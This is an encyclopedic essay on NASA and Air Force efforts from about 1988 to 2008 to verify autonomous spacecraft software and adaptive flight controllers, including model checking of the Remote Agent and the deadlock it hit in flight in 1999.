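# Early-2000s predictions about verifying autonomous and learning systems, and what happened

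## Autonomous spacecraft, learning flight controls and what it means to verify them

Autonomy software chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. During the 1990s and 2000s, NASA, the US Air Force and several university groups tried to work out how engineers could show before a flight that such software would do what it should. They focused mostly on spacecraft controllers that plan activities and respond to their own faults, and on aircraft flight controllers that change their own settings in the air, some of them with neural networks. They also published their expectations about which methods would work, and those expectations can now be checked against later flights, experiments and certification decisions.

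### Why NASA wanted autonomy

The motives for making spacecraft autonomous were cost and distance. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) put the cost of a traditional planetary mission, such as Galileo at Jupiter or Cassini at Saturn, at more than a billion dollars, with a ground crew of 100 to 300 people throughout. Most of that crew was there to cope with surprises. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, wanted missions "faster, better, and cheaper", and the new target was under $100 million, two to three years of development and a small ground team. Cutting staff without changing the software caused problems for Sojourner, the rover that reached Mars in 1997. Its small crew grew so tired over two months that they sent wrong commands and lost chances to do science.

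Controlling a distant spacecraft from the ground is slow and sometimes impossible. A signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, according to Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, and no signal gets through while a spacecraft is behind a planet. Cassini had to enter orbit around Saturn while behind the planet, without help from the ground. Engineers built command sequences for such maneuvers to survive many faults, but the analysis was expensive, so they reserved it for critical moments. At other times, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* by Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), a fault usually required the ground team to step in.

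### One goal through the Remote Agent

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Remote Agent to run a spacecraft from goals instead of the long lists of timed commands that operators had previously sent. In May 1999 it took control of the Deep Space One probe, the first time AI software had controlled an operational spacecraft. Its planner and scheduler turned goals into a plan, its executive broke the plan down into commands, and its diagnosis engine, Livingstone, inferred the state of the hardware and looked for repairs. The planner and Livingstone each combined a general-purpose reasoning engine with a model of how the spacecraft was built and behaved. A later mission could in principle keep the engines and replace the models.

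Bernard and colleagues describe how the system handled the goal of spending an hour a day on orbit determination, which means working out where the spacecraft is. The planner's model specified that this required pictures of certain asteroids, and the navigation software supplied the list. For each picture, the camera had to be working and ready, enough electrical power had to be free, and the spacecraft had to point steadily at the asteroid for the whole exposure. If it was pointing somewhere else, the planner added a turn. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan on the flight computer, and it left some slack in the start and end times so that small delays would not ruin the plan.

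The executive then expanded "take navigation images" into individual camera commands, while checking that the camera stayed on. Livingstone tracked the commands and predicted what the sensors should read. If the executive switched the camera on and the sensor still showed no current, Livingstone would search its model for the most likely combination of failures that fitted the readings, which might be a dead camera or a dead sensor. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares this to an engine warning light, which can mean a bad engine or a bad light. Livingstone would next propose the least demanding repair, perhaps resetting the camera or retrying the command. If every repair failed, the executive would discard the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby mode and request a new plan that didn't use the camera.

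The engines, the models, the goals and the day's events together produced that sequence of commands, which no engineer had written in advance. Anyone who wanted to verify the Remote Agent had to consider all four together.

### Flight controllers: looking settings up or learning them

An aircraft's flight controller works on a much shorter timescale. In the standard design, which Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, set out as their starting point, the controller measures the error *e* between the desired and the actual state and computes a command *u* from it:

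u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

The three K values are the gains. If they are too high, the controller over-corrects repeatedly and the aircraft oscillates, and if they are too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. For decades, engineers have been able to calculate the stable range reliably for gains that stay constant.

An aircraft handles differently at different speeds and altitudes. In gain scheduling, engineers account for this by computing a table of control gains for a number of flight conditions. In flight, the computer looks up the gains for the current airspeed and altitude, interpolating between neighbouring entries. The whole table exists before take-off, so engineers can examine it. Gain scheduling works less well where the aircraft's behaviour is strongly nonlinear, and the table has no entry for a condition nobody anticipated, such as the loss of an aileron.

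An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it operates. Jacklin and colleagues note that nearly all the learning algorithms share one form of update:

new parameter = old parameter + K_learn × learning error

The learning error is usually the difference between what the sensors measured and what the controller's current model of the aircraft predicted. The controller can use the improved model to recompute its gains. Alternatively, a learning component can add corrections to the output of an ordinary controller, as a neural network did in a design for NASA's F-15 research aircraft.

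Adaptive flight control predates the use of neural networks. One of the three X-15 rocket planes carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which needed no gain schedule because it raised its gains until it detected oscillation, then lowered them. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains. The aircraft broke up in a fatal accident on 15 November 1967. In their simulation, they represented an electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the adaptive gains could not recover the aircraft. The simulation did not reproduce every reported event, such as the pilot's recovery from the spin, so it is only a plausible account of the crash.

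Jacklin and colleagues argue that the hard part of verifying such a controller is showing that its learning settles on a good answer, does so within the few seconds an aircraft may have, and stays stable on the way. The result can depend on the starting values, because the algorithm may stop at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Engineers cannot prescribe those values, since a pilot may switch the controller on, or the computer may restart, in mid-flight. Good performance can also spoil the learning, because once the aircraft flies smoothly the commands hardly vary and the algorithm starts fitting its model to sensor noise. These problems can arise without any randomness in the software. An adaptive program does the same thing every time if it has the same inputs and starting values, but nobody can guarantee those conditions in the air.

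### Frozen and online-learning networks

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) distinguish two kinds of network in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*. A frozen network, which they call "pre-trained", finishes learning before use, and its weights then stay fixed. An online-learning network keeps changing its weights in operation. The F-15 programme used a frozen network to hold data about the aircraft's normal aerodynamics and an online-learning network to adjust to changes.

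A frozen network is a fixed function, so engineers can feed it inputs, compare its outputs with the right values and measure the errors. This makes it easier to verify than a network that learns online, but still not easy. Mackall and colleagues warned that a low average error does not prove adequate training across the whole range of flight conditions. They wanted separate test data and checks on how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the inputs. They offered much less on verifying online-learning networks, and left that subject to research then under way at NASA.

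Menzies and Pecheur (2004) observe in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* that adaptation may make any earlier certification obsolete, because the system in use is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. Certification here means a regulator's formal acceptance that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the aviation software rules of the time, software in service was expected to behave as it had during testing.

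### What there is to verify

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Pecheur's examples require that two processes never use the same resource at once, that a process which locks a resource eventually releases it, and that it does so within 30 milliseconds. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification, or the finished system, does what its users need. Mackall and colleagues use the engineers' slogans "Build the Product Right" for verification and "Build the Right Product" for validation.

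The distinction matters for software that reasons from models. If the Remote Agent's model had described the camera wrongly, the planner could have produced a plan that satisfied every constraint in the model and still failed, and checking the plan against the model would not have revealed the error. Learning systems have a related difficulty, since much of what a network should do is implicit in its training data. Mackall and colleagues therefore ask for written requirements on the training data, the range of the outputs and the error that the rest of the system can tolerate.

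### Why testing was not enough

The usual way to verify software is scenario testing. Testers connect the program to a harness, feed it a prepared series of inputs and compare its outputs with what they expected. This worked fairly well for conventional spacecraft, because human operators triggered each command sequence through a channel that the testers could also use. Pecheur gives three reasons why scenario testing works badly for autonomy software.

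An autonomous system closes the control loop on board, with the program reading its own sensors and issuing its own commands. Testers therefore have fewer places to attach a harness and a harder time getting the program into the situation they want to examine.

An autonomous program must also handle a far larger range of situations. When people are in charge, they choose the response to an unusual combination of events when it happens. An autonomous program implicitly contains a response to every combination, and that response may depend on what happened earlier. The number of combinations grows exponentially. By comparison, Menzies and Pecheur count about 611 documented tests of the Remote Agent before launch. More than 500 of them ran on fast simulators that included only some of the flight software, and only one ran on the actual satellite. For the planner, the testers limited the number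 of tests by choosing cases so that every pair of input values appeared together at least once. The number of tests then grew only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but this method can miss a fault that requires three particular values at once.

Pecheur's remaining reason is concurrency. Several parts of the program run at the same time, and small differences in timing can change the order in which they act. The same test can therefore pass on one run and fail on another, so a pass does not show that the program handles even that one scenario correctly. The deadlock that halted the Remote Agent in flight in 1999 was an error of this kind. A second copy of the software would have given little protection, because it would have contained the same design error. Duplicate hardware works because parts wear out at different times.

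Bernard and colleagues at NASA argued that the Remote Agent's behaviour was predictable within an envelope, like that of conventional fault protection, and that testing could build confidence in it in the same way. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, Smith, Millar and colleagues on the test team set a more ambitious objective for the experiment, which was to find a credible strategy that would scale up to missions relying fully on autonomy.

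### From monitoring to proof

Menzies and Pecheur order the available methods from testing through runtime monitoring, static analysis and model checking to theorem proving. They say that methods further along this list tend to give stronger conclusions and need more expertise, with exceptions such as static analysis.

Runtime monitoring checks the events in a running program against a specification, either live or afterwards from a log. A live monitor can also limit the system or switch it off when it breaks a condition. Monitoring needs little computing power and works on very large programs. It covers only the runs that take place, though some monitors can detect timing patterns that are likely to cause a deadlock even when none occurred in that run.

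Static analysis examines source code without running it. The commercial tool PolySpace coloured each piece of code green if it was certain to be free of particular errors, such as division by zero, red if an error was certain, and orange if the analysis was inconclusive. Green guarantees the absence of those errors, but not that a planner makes sensible plans. The tools run automatically, but a NASA trial found that using them took a lot of labour and a good understanding of their algorithms, mainly because there were many orange warnings and most were false alarms.

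Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for violations of a property. The checker starts from the initial states, applies every possible next step, and records the states it has visited so that it does not explore them again. When it finds a violation, it prints the path that led there. It also controls the order in which concurrent parts act and can try every order, which no test harness could do. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the model.

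Model checking is limited by state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as a system gains components or variables. Twenty on/off switches have about a million combined settings and thirty have about a billion, while Pecheur put the capacity of the tools around 2000 at several million states. Some checkers can handle larger systems by processing whole sets of states at once, but this doesn't help with every system. Engineers therefore use abstraction, leaving out or merging details until the model is small enough to check, at the risk of removing a detail that mattered. In Pecheur's experience, translating the program into a model took more time than the checking and needed someone who understood both the software and the tool. Writing the properties to check also takes skill. Menzies and Pecheur show how a plain sentence about a lift door opening no more than twice between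 two floors becomes a formula with several levels of nested "until" operators.

In theorem proving, the user and a computer build a logical proof that the program meets its requirement. The proof can cover systems with an unlimited number of states, but the method demands the most of its users, who have to guide the argument by hand. Menzies and Pecheur wrote in 2004 that industry mostly regarded theorem proving as impractical, although they thought better automation might change this.

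Only the monitoring end of this line suits systems that learn in operation, because their programs change after an analyst has examined them. Pecheur considered any advance analysis of such systems problematic. He suggested verifying each change on board before it took effect. The verifier would then have to fit in the flight computer's memory and finish its work while the vehicle kept flying.

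## What researchers and agencies expected, 1988 to 2008

Between 1988 and 2008, researchers and agencies wrote many predictions, including that each change would be verified on board. They gave dates for few of them. Most of the predictions were conditional, for example that developers would use a tool if it became convenient, or that a technology had no future unless someone proved it safe. In other cases, researchers and agencies promised results from research that had only just begun.

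This makes the expectations harder to score in hindsight. A prediction that developers will use a tool once it is convenient fails only if the tool becomes convenient and developers still ignore it. Similarly, people would have to adopt a technology without proof of its safety to refute the claim that it has no future without that proof. If nobody adopts it, the claim hasn't been tested much. A statement that something "can" happen is even harder to refute.

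### Guarantees about the worst behaviour

The earliest of these documents is *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), which John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote for NASA's Langley Research Center. He wrote mostly about expert systems, which draw conclusions by applying many hand-written if-then rules. He thought that without compelling evidence that people could trust such software, it would not and should not be used in many places where it could do a lot of good.

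Rushby expected the most persuasive evidence to concern how badly a system could perform. He distinguished its desired competency, how well its users hope it will perform, from its minimum competency, the worst performance they will accept. One of his examples was a program that plans how to load cargo onto an aircraft. Testers can compare its plans with those of an experienced quartermaster, but this evidence is informal, and a program that usually does well might still produce a dangerous plan. A guarantee that the program will never put the aircraft's centre of gravity outside the allowed range is precise enough to test or prove. He suggested that such guarantees, more than demonstrations of skill, might decide whether AI software got into serious use.

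Rushby also concluded that software with the most stringent requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour. Some AI researchers argued that their programs didn't have to be consistent or cover every case, because people don't either. Rushby accepted this for research but not for a system that advises pilots in an emergency.

He therefore recommended that, in the near term, developers of critical systems abandon expert systems whose rules had no causal model behind them, meaning no explicit account of how the aircraft or machine worked. He wanted researchers to write testable minimum requirements, find systematic ways of generating test cases, and investigate whether simple formulas could replace some expert systems. A study of hailstorm forecasting provided a little evidence for the last idea. Six of seven linear formulas, each fitted to one human forecaster's judgments on 75 cases,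 beat an expert system on those same cases. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system beat all seven, but it did only slightly better than a formula fitted to the actual storms, with a correlation of 0.38 against 0.36.

For the longer term, Rushby recommended languages with exact meanings for representing knowledge, methods for finding contradictions and gaps in a set of rules, and system designs that guaranteed minimum competency. He also asked for reliability records, since there seemed to be no systematic failure data for any AI software.

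### Model checking for ordinary developers

When Pecheur was writing in about 2000, verification specialists did most model checking of software, usually on programs that someone else had already written. He predicted that ordinary developers would "definitely use it" if the model checker became "just another button next to the source-level debugger", the tool programmers use to step through their code and find mistakes. He made a weaker claim about mathematical verification in general, writing that it "can become the key enabling factor" for autonomous systems, because they have to work reliably with little or no human supervision.

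Pecheur was optimistic because the Remote Agent separated its engine from its models. The engine's designers could verify it once, probably by theorem proving, and everyone else could then trust it as a C programmer trusts a compiler. He thought the models were abstract enough for a program to translate them directly into a model checker's language and translate any errors back, so the people who wrote the models would never have to learn that language.

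He did not expect this to cover everything. A good model and a sound engine can still fail in combination, for instance when a planner uses shortcuts in its search and misses a plan that exists. He thought model checking could not verify the two together, so he proposed running the real engine in a simulator while a test driver systematically tried different faults and timings. He said his group would develop this for Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis engine, "in the coming months", one of the few approximate deadlines in this literature.

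Pecheur also warned that finding no errors in a model did not prove the design correct. A property that holds for a system with four components might fail for one with five. So he valued model checking mainly for exploring a design and finding its errors early, and he expected engineers to keep testing the finished software.

### Neural networks in flight controllers

Broderick (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, expected neural networks to come into practical use before verification methods designed for them. He thought that as networks gained acceptance and worked successfully in safety-critical systems, engineers would be able to move from standard quality assurance to more suitable methods. Rushby, by contrast, had wanted evidence before use. Broderick wrote on a NASA graduate research grant, when NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center needed a way to evaluate a neural flight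 controller before testing it on an F-15. He was more cautious than his forecast suggests, since he also drew up an extended version of NASA's standard process for engineers to apply to the controller before it flew.

In 2002, Mackall and colleagues wrote a fuller guide whose stated purpose was certification. For frozen networks, they expected an ordinary software verification process to work with some additions. Engineers would train a network on increasingly complex data until it reached its minimum error with as few weights as possible. After the usual checks on test data, they would check that the weights had not changed when loaded into the aircraft's system. They would also look for unexpected jumps in the output between known data points and ask pilots to evaluate the result. Conventional tests would be enough for the code that ran the network.

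The guide covers only one online-learning network design in detail, the Dynamic Cell Structure used in early versions of the F-15 system. Mackall and colleagues wanted engineers to check how long such a network took to adapt and whether they were using stability proofs appropriately. They did not predict when or whether NASA's research would produce a full method for such networks.

The clearest timetable is in NASA's *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control* (2007), a plan for adaptive controllers that would help airliners land safely after faults, damage or a loss of control. NASA counted at least eight transport accidents between 1977 and 2005 that involved serious damage to the airframe or control surfaces, with 1,114 deaths in total. The plan's five-year roadmap, which would end in about 2012, set "aggressive but realistic goals" for aircraft then being designed. However, its overall goal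 was a validated set of design tools and techniques, which NASA could deliver even if no airliner ever carried an adaptive controller.

NASA quoted a 2004 review by the National Research Council, a US advisory body. One of the review's panels predicted, without saying when, that applications of intelligent flight control "will one day be integrated into civilian transport". NASA acknowledged in the plan that self-modifying software did not fit the validation process then required for certification, and that using the research in the national airspace depended heavily on solving this problem.

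### The Air Force and the cost of certification

The US Air Force saw cost as the main problem. In August 2002 it awarded Lockheed Martin $999,957 for a study, according to the contract notice, *Validation and Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems (VVAICS)* (US Air Force, 2002). Tallant, Bose and colleagues (2005) reported the study's preliminary results in *Validation & Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems*. They expected the military's adoption of advanced controllers to depend on "affordable V&V strategies", meaning ways to verify and validate the controllers that reduce the cost and time of certification.

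The projections themselves appear in slides by Walter Storm of Lockheed Martin from just after the period. According to Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems in a Model-Based Development*, testing already consumed more than a third of development cost, and the number of testing hours in future military programmes would triple. He estimated that an hour of full system testing cost about $1,260 once he had included the simulators, flight hardware, staff, building and electricity. The projected increases over a baseline system were:

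| | Total development cost | Verification and validation cost | Length of the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of controller for one aircraft | about +50% | about +100% | about +50% |
| New type of controller for several aircraft | about +100% | about +150% | about +125% |

The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines how long the whole project takes.

Hoffman (2009), a colleague at the Air Force Research Laboratory, made a stronger claim in *Safety Certification Challenges for Future Air Force Systems*. He argued that because software was growing exponentially in size and complexity, the cost of certifying it would grow exponentially too. He didn't think better test automation would save enough hours to solve the problem. The Lockheed Martin figures rise steeply, but they compare kinds of system rather than successive years, so they cannot establish an exponential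 trend. The forecast also assumes that engineers would keep relying on tests as they had before, the practice Hoffman wanted to change.

In *Model-based Approach to Validation and Verification of Flight Critical Software*, Jaw, Van and colleagues (2008) likewise described the time and cost of development and certification as "escalating at an alarming rate". Vince Crum co-wrote both this paper and the one by Tallant and colleagues, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

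Hoffman proposed that engineers replace much of their testing with mathematical analysis, and rely less on assurance before flight and more on runtime technology that kept the aircraft within safe limits. Storm recommended model checking wherever it already worked and expected it to improve rapidly. In a trial on software that manages a drone's duplicate sensors, model checking found 12 errors and testing found none. He noted that the testing had not been comprehensive, and none of the 12 errors fell into the two classes that affect flight safety. Both men were presenting an Air Force programme to develop these alternatives, so they had a reason to emphasise how expensive the existing methods would become.

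### Whether the methods already existed

Researchers disagreed most directly about whether they already had the methods they needed. In a survey dated July 2004 and published in 2005, Menzies and Pecheur concluded that there were "enough alternative readily-available methods" to verify and validate AI software. They told developers not to be afraid of AI and predicted that its use would spread. Their claim included adaptive systems, for which they gave five criteria.

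An analyst should first test a learner on data it was not trained on. Menzies and Pecheur cite a model of software development effort whose predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with its training data but under 0.25 with data from another project. The analyst should also measure how accuracy changes as the learner receives more data. This would help show whether a controller could adapt fast enough to save an aircraft whose left flaps had suddenly frozen.

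Filters around the learner could reject inputs unlike any it had handled before and catch suspicious outputs. In an example using flight simulator data, the data from one type of failure mostly resembled what the learner had handled before, while much of the data from another type fell well outside that range. If a filter raised an alarm, the system might hand control to the pilot.

The remaining criteria were stability and readability. Menzies and Pecheur used "stability" to mean that a learner reaches the same result on different runs, which is not the same as an aircraft it controls flying stably. Readability meant that a person could understand what the learner had learned, and they conceded that the weights of a neural network fail this test.

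These are practical checks, but the survey gives no complete example of an analyst using them to approve a flight controller. Its experiment on learning rates used decision trees, a simpler kind of learner, and six standard data sets on topics such as soybeans and credit. Pecheur had been more doubtful a few years earlier, when he called advance analysis of adaptive systems problematic. The 2004 criteria do not remove that difficulty, since they rely largely on sampling the learner's behaviour and watching it in use.

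In 2005, Jacklin and colleagues were less confident about flight controllers. They knew of no general mathematical method for guaranteeing that a learning algorithm would settle on an answer within a given time, unless engineers made assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics. They expected certification to require several tools and methods together. In *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, a set of slides for an October 2006 meeting, Jacklin called the available methods a "(partial) solution".

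Two years later, in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) wrote that techniques for evaluating adaptive controllers were still in their infancy, and he listed gaps that ranged from writing the requirements to proving stability. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had not approved any adaptive flight controllers except those that used gain scheduling. Jacklin repeated a warning from the 2005 paper that learning controllers "will never become part of the future unless" someone could prove the software highly safe and reliable. He was referring to civil airspace, and he allowed that the military might tolerate some failures over restricted areas.

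Jacklin was also answering software developers who believed their existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, the standard for airborne software. He agreed that they could write all the necessary documents, but the standard contained no measure of whether a plan for testing a learning controller was good enough. The FAA and its designated engineering representatives had to judge that without a previously approved adaptive controller for comparison.

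The two sides were therefore partly applying different standards. Menzies and Pecheur asked whether an analyst had useful methods for examining an adaptive system, while Jacklin asked whether the results would persuade a regulator to let one fly. An analyst could have useful methods whose results still wouldn't persuade a regulator. Both sides agreed that trust had to come before wide use, since the 2004 survey opens with the warning that AI won't spread unless developers can trust it.

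Jacklin thought detailed simulation would very likely be part of any future certification. If nobody could show that a controller was reliable in every condition and after every failure, he thought developers would have to either narrow what it had to do until they could verify it, or fly it with tools that continuously monitored its performance.

### Claims to check against the record

| Claim in plain words | Source | Condition or date |
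|---|---|---|
| Guarantees about the worst behaviour of AI software may matter more to its adoption than demonstrations of skill. | Rushby, 1988 | Developers can state precise minimum requirements. |
| Ordinary developers will use model checking. | Pecheur, about 2000 | It becomes as convenient as a button beside the debugger. |
| Adaptive systems may need on-board verification of each change before it takes effect. | Pecheur, about 2000 | The check fits the computer's memory and the time available. |
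| Existing methods are enough to verify and validate AI software, including adaptive systems. | Menzies and Pecheur, 2004 | None; the claim was about methods available at the time. |
| NASA will produce validated tools for designing adaptive controllers that keep damaged aircraft flying safely. | NASA, 2007 | Within five years, so by about 2012. |
| Learning controllers will not enter civil use. | Jacklin, 2008 | Unless someone proves them highly safe and reliable. |
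| Certification costs will rise exponentially as software grows larger and more complex. | Hoffman, 2009 | Engineers continue to rely mainly on testing; no date. |

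## The Remote Agent deadlock: model checking before and after the 1999 flight

Pecheur recommended model checking partly because it can find timing errors that ordinary tests miss. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center model-checked part of the Remote Agent software in 1997, and a separate team tested the whole system by conventional means. In May 1999 a timing error stopped the software in flight. The error matched one that the Ames group had found two years earlier in a different piece of code.

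### The 1997 study

The group chose the executive, the component that turns plans into commands, while it was still in development. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they checked the executive's core services in April and May 1997 with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs.

The executive ran many tasks at once, and one task might need the camera on while another needed it off. A task therefore had to lock the condition it needed in a shared table before bringing it about. A separate database recorded which conditions currently held on the spacecraft. A background program called the daemon waited until the table or the database changed, then compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon was supposed to interrupt every task that depended on it.

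This part of the executive was about 3,000 lines of Lisp. SPIN could not read Lisp, so the group rewrote the program by hand as a 500-line model in Promela, SPIN's language. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions to limit the number of states.

They made most of these cuts by judgment, without proving that every error in the Lisp would also appear in the model. Finding no errors in the model would therefore not have shown that the executive had none. Each error they did find in the model turned out to be an error in the Lisp as well.

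The group then checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. They wrote this as an assertion, a condition that SPIN tests whenever it reaches a particular line, and put one at the end of each task. The second was that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it will eventually stop, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it. That property concerns a whole sequence of events, so they wrote it in temporal logic:

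[] (condition broken → <> tasks informed)

The symbol [] means "at every moment" and <> means "now or at some later moment".

SPIN's searches led the group to five errors. One broke the first property because the daemon could interrupt a task while it was releasing a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had written the code so that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the release step itself from interruption.

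Three errors broke the second property, and one of these became important later. After comparing the table with the database, the daemon checked whether any new event had arrived while it was busy. If none had, it went to sleep. If a condition failed in the short gap between that check and the sleep, the daemon would miss the change it was meant to detect. The group suggested preventing any other task from running during the gap. The fifth error was a minor inefficiency that made some code run twice instead of once.

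SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in different versions of the model, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory and taking between half a second and 20 seconds. The human work took far longer, however, with about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks to build the model and about one week for the verification.

According to Havelund and colleagues, the executive's programmers thought the study had identified a major design flaw and found errors that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001), the journal article on the study, reports the same opinion without the "probably". Neither account compares the study with testing of the same version of the code over the same number of weeks. The 1999 flight, two years after the study, provided better evidence for the programmers' opinion, at least for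 one kind of error.

### The test campaign

The 1997 study was a trial of the technology, and NASA approved the Remote Agent for flight on the basis of conventional tests. The testers' main difficulty was access to realistic equipment. On one of the most realistic test systems they could run only ten tests in four weeks, because other teams needed it too and it ran no faster than real time. They therefore did most of their work on simpler simulators. Bernard and colleagues give these figures:

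| Test system | Equipment | Speed compared with real time | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Simulators written by the Remote Agent team | 35 times faster | About 269, all of the planner |
| Babybed | Similar simulators, with a PowerPC processor | 7 times faster | More than 300 |
| Papabed | Flight processor and the mission's official simulators | Same | 10 |
| Hotbench | Flight processor and some spare flight hardware | Same | 10 |
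| Deep Space One testbed | Flight processor and some spare flight hardware | Same | 2 |

These add up to at least 591, slightly below the 611 that Menzies and Pecheur counted. The team repeated the tests in the first two rows for each of six software releases. Four engineers working half-time designed, ran and analysed the tests over six months.

Published counts of the bugs differ much more. Havelund and colleagues put the number at 100 to 200 over 18 months. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team found and fixed more than 800 in six months on the simpler simulators. Bernard and colleagues list 580 formal problem reports over two years, some of which were change requests or reminders. The counts evidently cover different things, and developers often fixed bugs without reporting them. On any of these counts, testing found far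 more bugs than the five from the 1997 study, although it also covered far more code.

The planner received the most attention. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports that 289 planner cases took six work-weeks to run and analyse, even with automated tools. Some cases changed a single value in a scenario known to work, which made the cause of a failure easy to identify. Others covered every pair of values. Together, these two sets exposed 129 defects, and another 64 were found in other ways.

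Smith and colleagues knew of no way to measure how much of a planner's behaviour a set of tests covers, so they could not say how reliable the finished planner was. Testers had chosen many of the test values by intuition, assuming, for example, that the spacecraft would never need more than 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took over an hour. The team also found by luck a defect that tests of pairs of values could easily miss, because it depended on three durations: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the time needed to turn to the first asteroid.

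In March 1999 the mission's managers made a late request that the team leave the camera on and limit the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one, which left less slack between activities, so the planner sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid this. It also identified 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. The tests revealed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of possible start times.

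By then the team no longer fixed every bug it found. From January 1999 a board of senior members voted on each proposed change, because any change altered a system that had already passed several rounds of tests. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Where it could, the team avoided known bugs by restricting what the software would have to do in flight.

None of this work exposed the deadlock. It did not appear during more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight system testbed. Nicola Muscettola, one of the Remote Agent's developers, told the trade journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

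### Five days in May 1999

The team had expected three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May, and had planned to begin with a simple 12-hour exercise. On 6 May a fault unrelated to the experiment put the spacecraft into its protective mode, and recovery took about a week. The mission's managers then took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With one week left, the team skipped the exercise and went straight to the two-day scenario. As a precaution, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch the Remote Agent off.

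At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, a radio message confirmed that the Remote Agent was in control. The planner's search soon diverged from the ground tests, which worried the team until they found that the list of target asteroids on board differed from the one on the test system. The planner still produced a correct plan. The Remote Agent then coped with a simulated fault in the camera switch, made a new plan, took its navigation pictures and started the ion engine.

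At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engineers realised that the Remote Agent had not sent the planned command to stop the engine thrusting. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the rest of the Remote Agent was working and the spacecraft was in no danger. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run. They estimated that the run had met 70% of the experiment's objectives.

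By late afternoon they had traced the fault to two of the executive's tasks, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. They wrote a correction and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, then tested both overnight in about ten hours. On Wednesday the mission's managers accepted the new scenario but refused to send the correction, because it had not been tested enough. They also thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur, since it had never occurred on the ground.

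The ground tests were weak evidence for that second judgment. If the 3,000 runs without a deadlock had reproduced flight conditions, the chance of a deadlock in any one run would probably have been below one in a thousand. But the deadlock occurred within a day on the first run in space. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which tasks run is highly sensitive to the operating environment, so timing in flight may have differed from timing on the ground in a way that made the deadlock more likely. The managers still had a reasonable case for refusing the correction, because a six-hour run gave the error less time to occur and the team had a tested procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did.

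The six-hour scenario ran on Friday 21 May, and the deadlock did not return. But while the ion engine was starting, a status message was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, which therefore stopped the start-up sequence and continued with a wrong record of the engine's state. The error was harmless. The team had known that lost messages could cause such errors and that resending the readings periodically would have prevented this one, but had considered that fix outside the scope of the experiment. Model checking could have revealed little new to them about this weakness.

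The team reported that the two runs together met 100% of the objectives. Each objective was an ability to demonstrate, such as planning on board or replanning after a failure, so one success was enough. No objective required a particular level of reliability.

### How two tasks came to wait for each other

The deadlock arose from a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent parts of a program act in a particular order. The two tasks worked in rounds, each sleeping until the other signalled it, then doing some work and signalling back. A signal woke a task only if it was already asleep. To avoid missing signals that arrived while it was busy, a task compared a counter of past signals with the value it had recorded in the previous round. If the counter had gone up, the task continued without sleeping.

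The table shows one unlucky sequence. The tasks are labeled A and B, and the counter of signals to A is assumed to start at 7.

| Step | Task A | Task B | Signals sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counter with its own note. Both are 7, so its next instruction is to sleep. | Has not yet sent its next signal. | 7 |
| 2 | Has not yet gone to sleep when the system switches to task B. | Signals A. Nobody is asleep, so the signal wakes nobody. | 8 |
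| 3 | Still paused. | Finds no new signal from A and goes to sleep. | 8 |
| 4 | Resumes at its next instruction and goes to sleep. | Asleep. | 8 |
| 5 | Will signal B only after B wakes it. | Will signal A only after A wakes it. | 8 |

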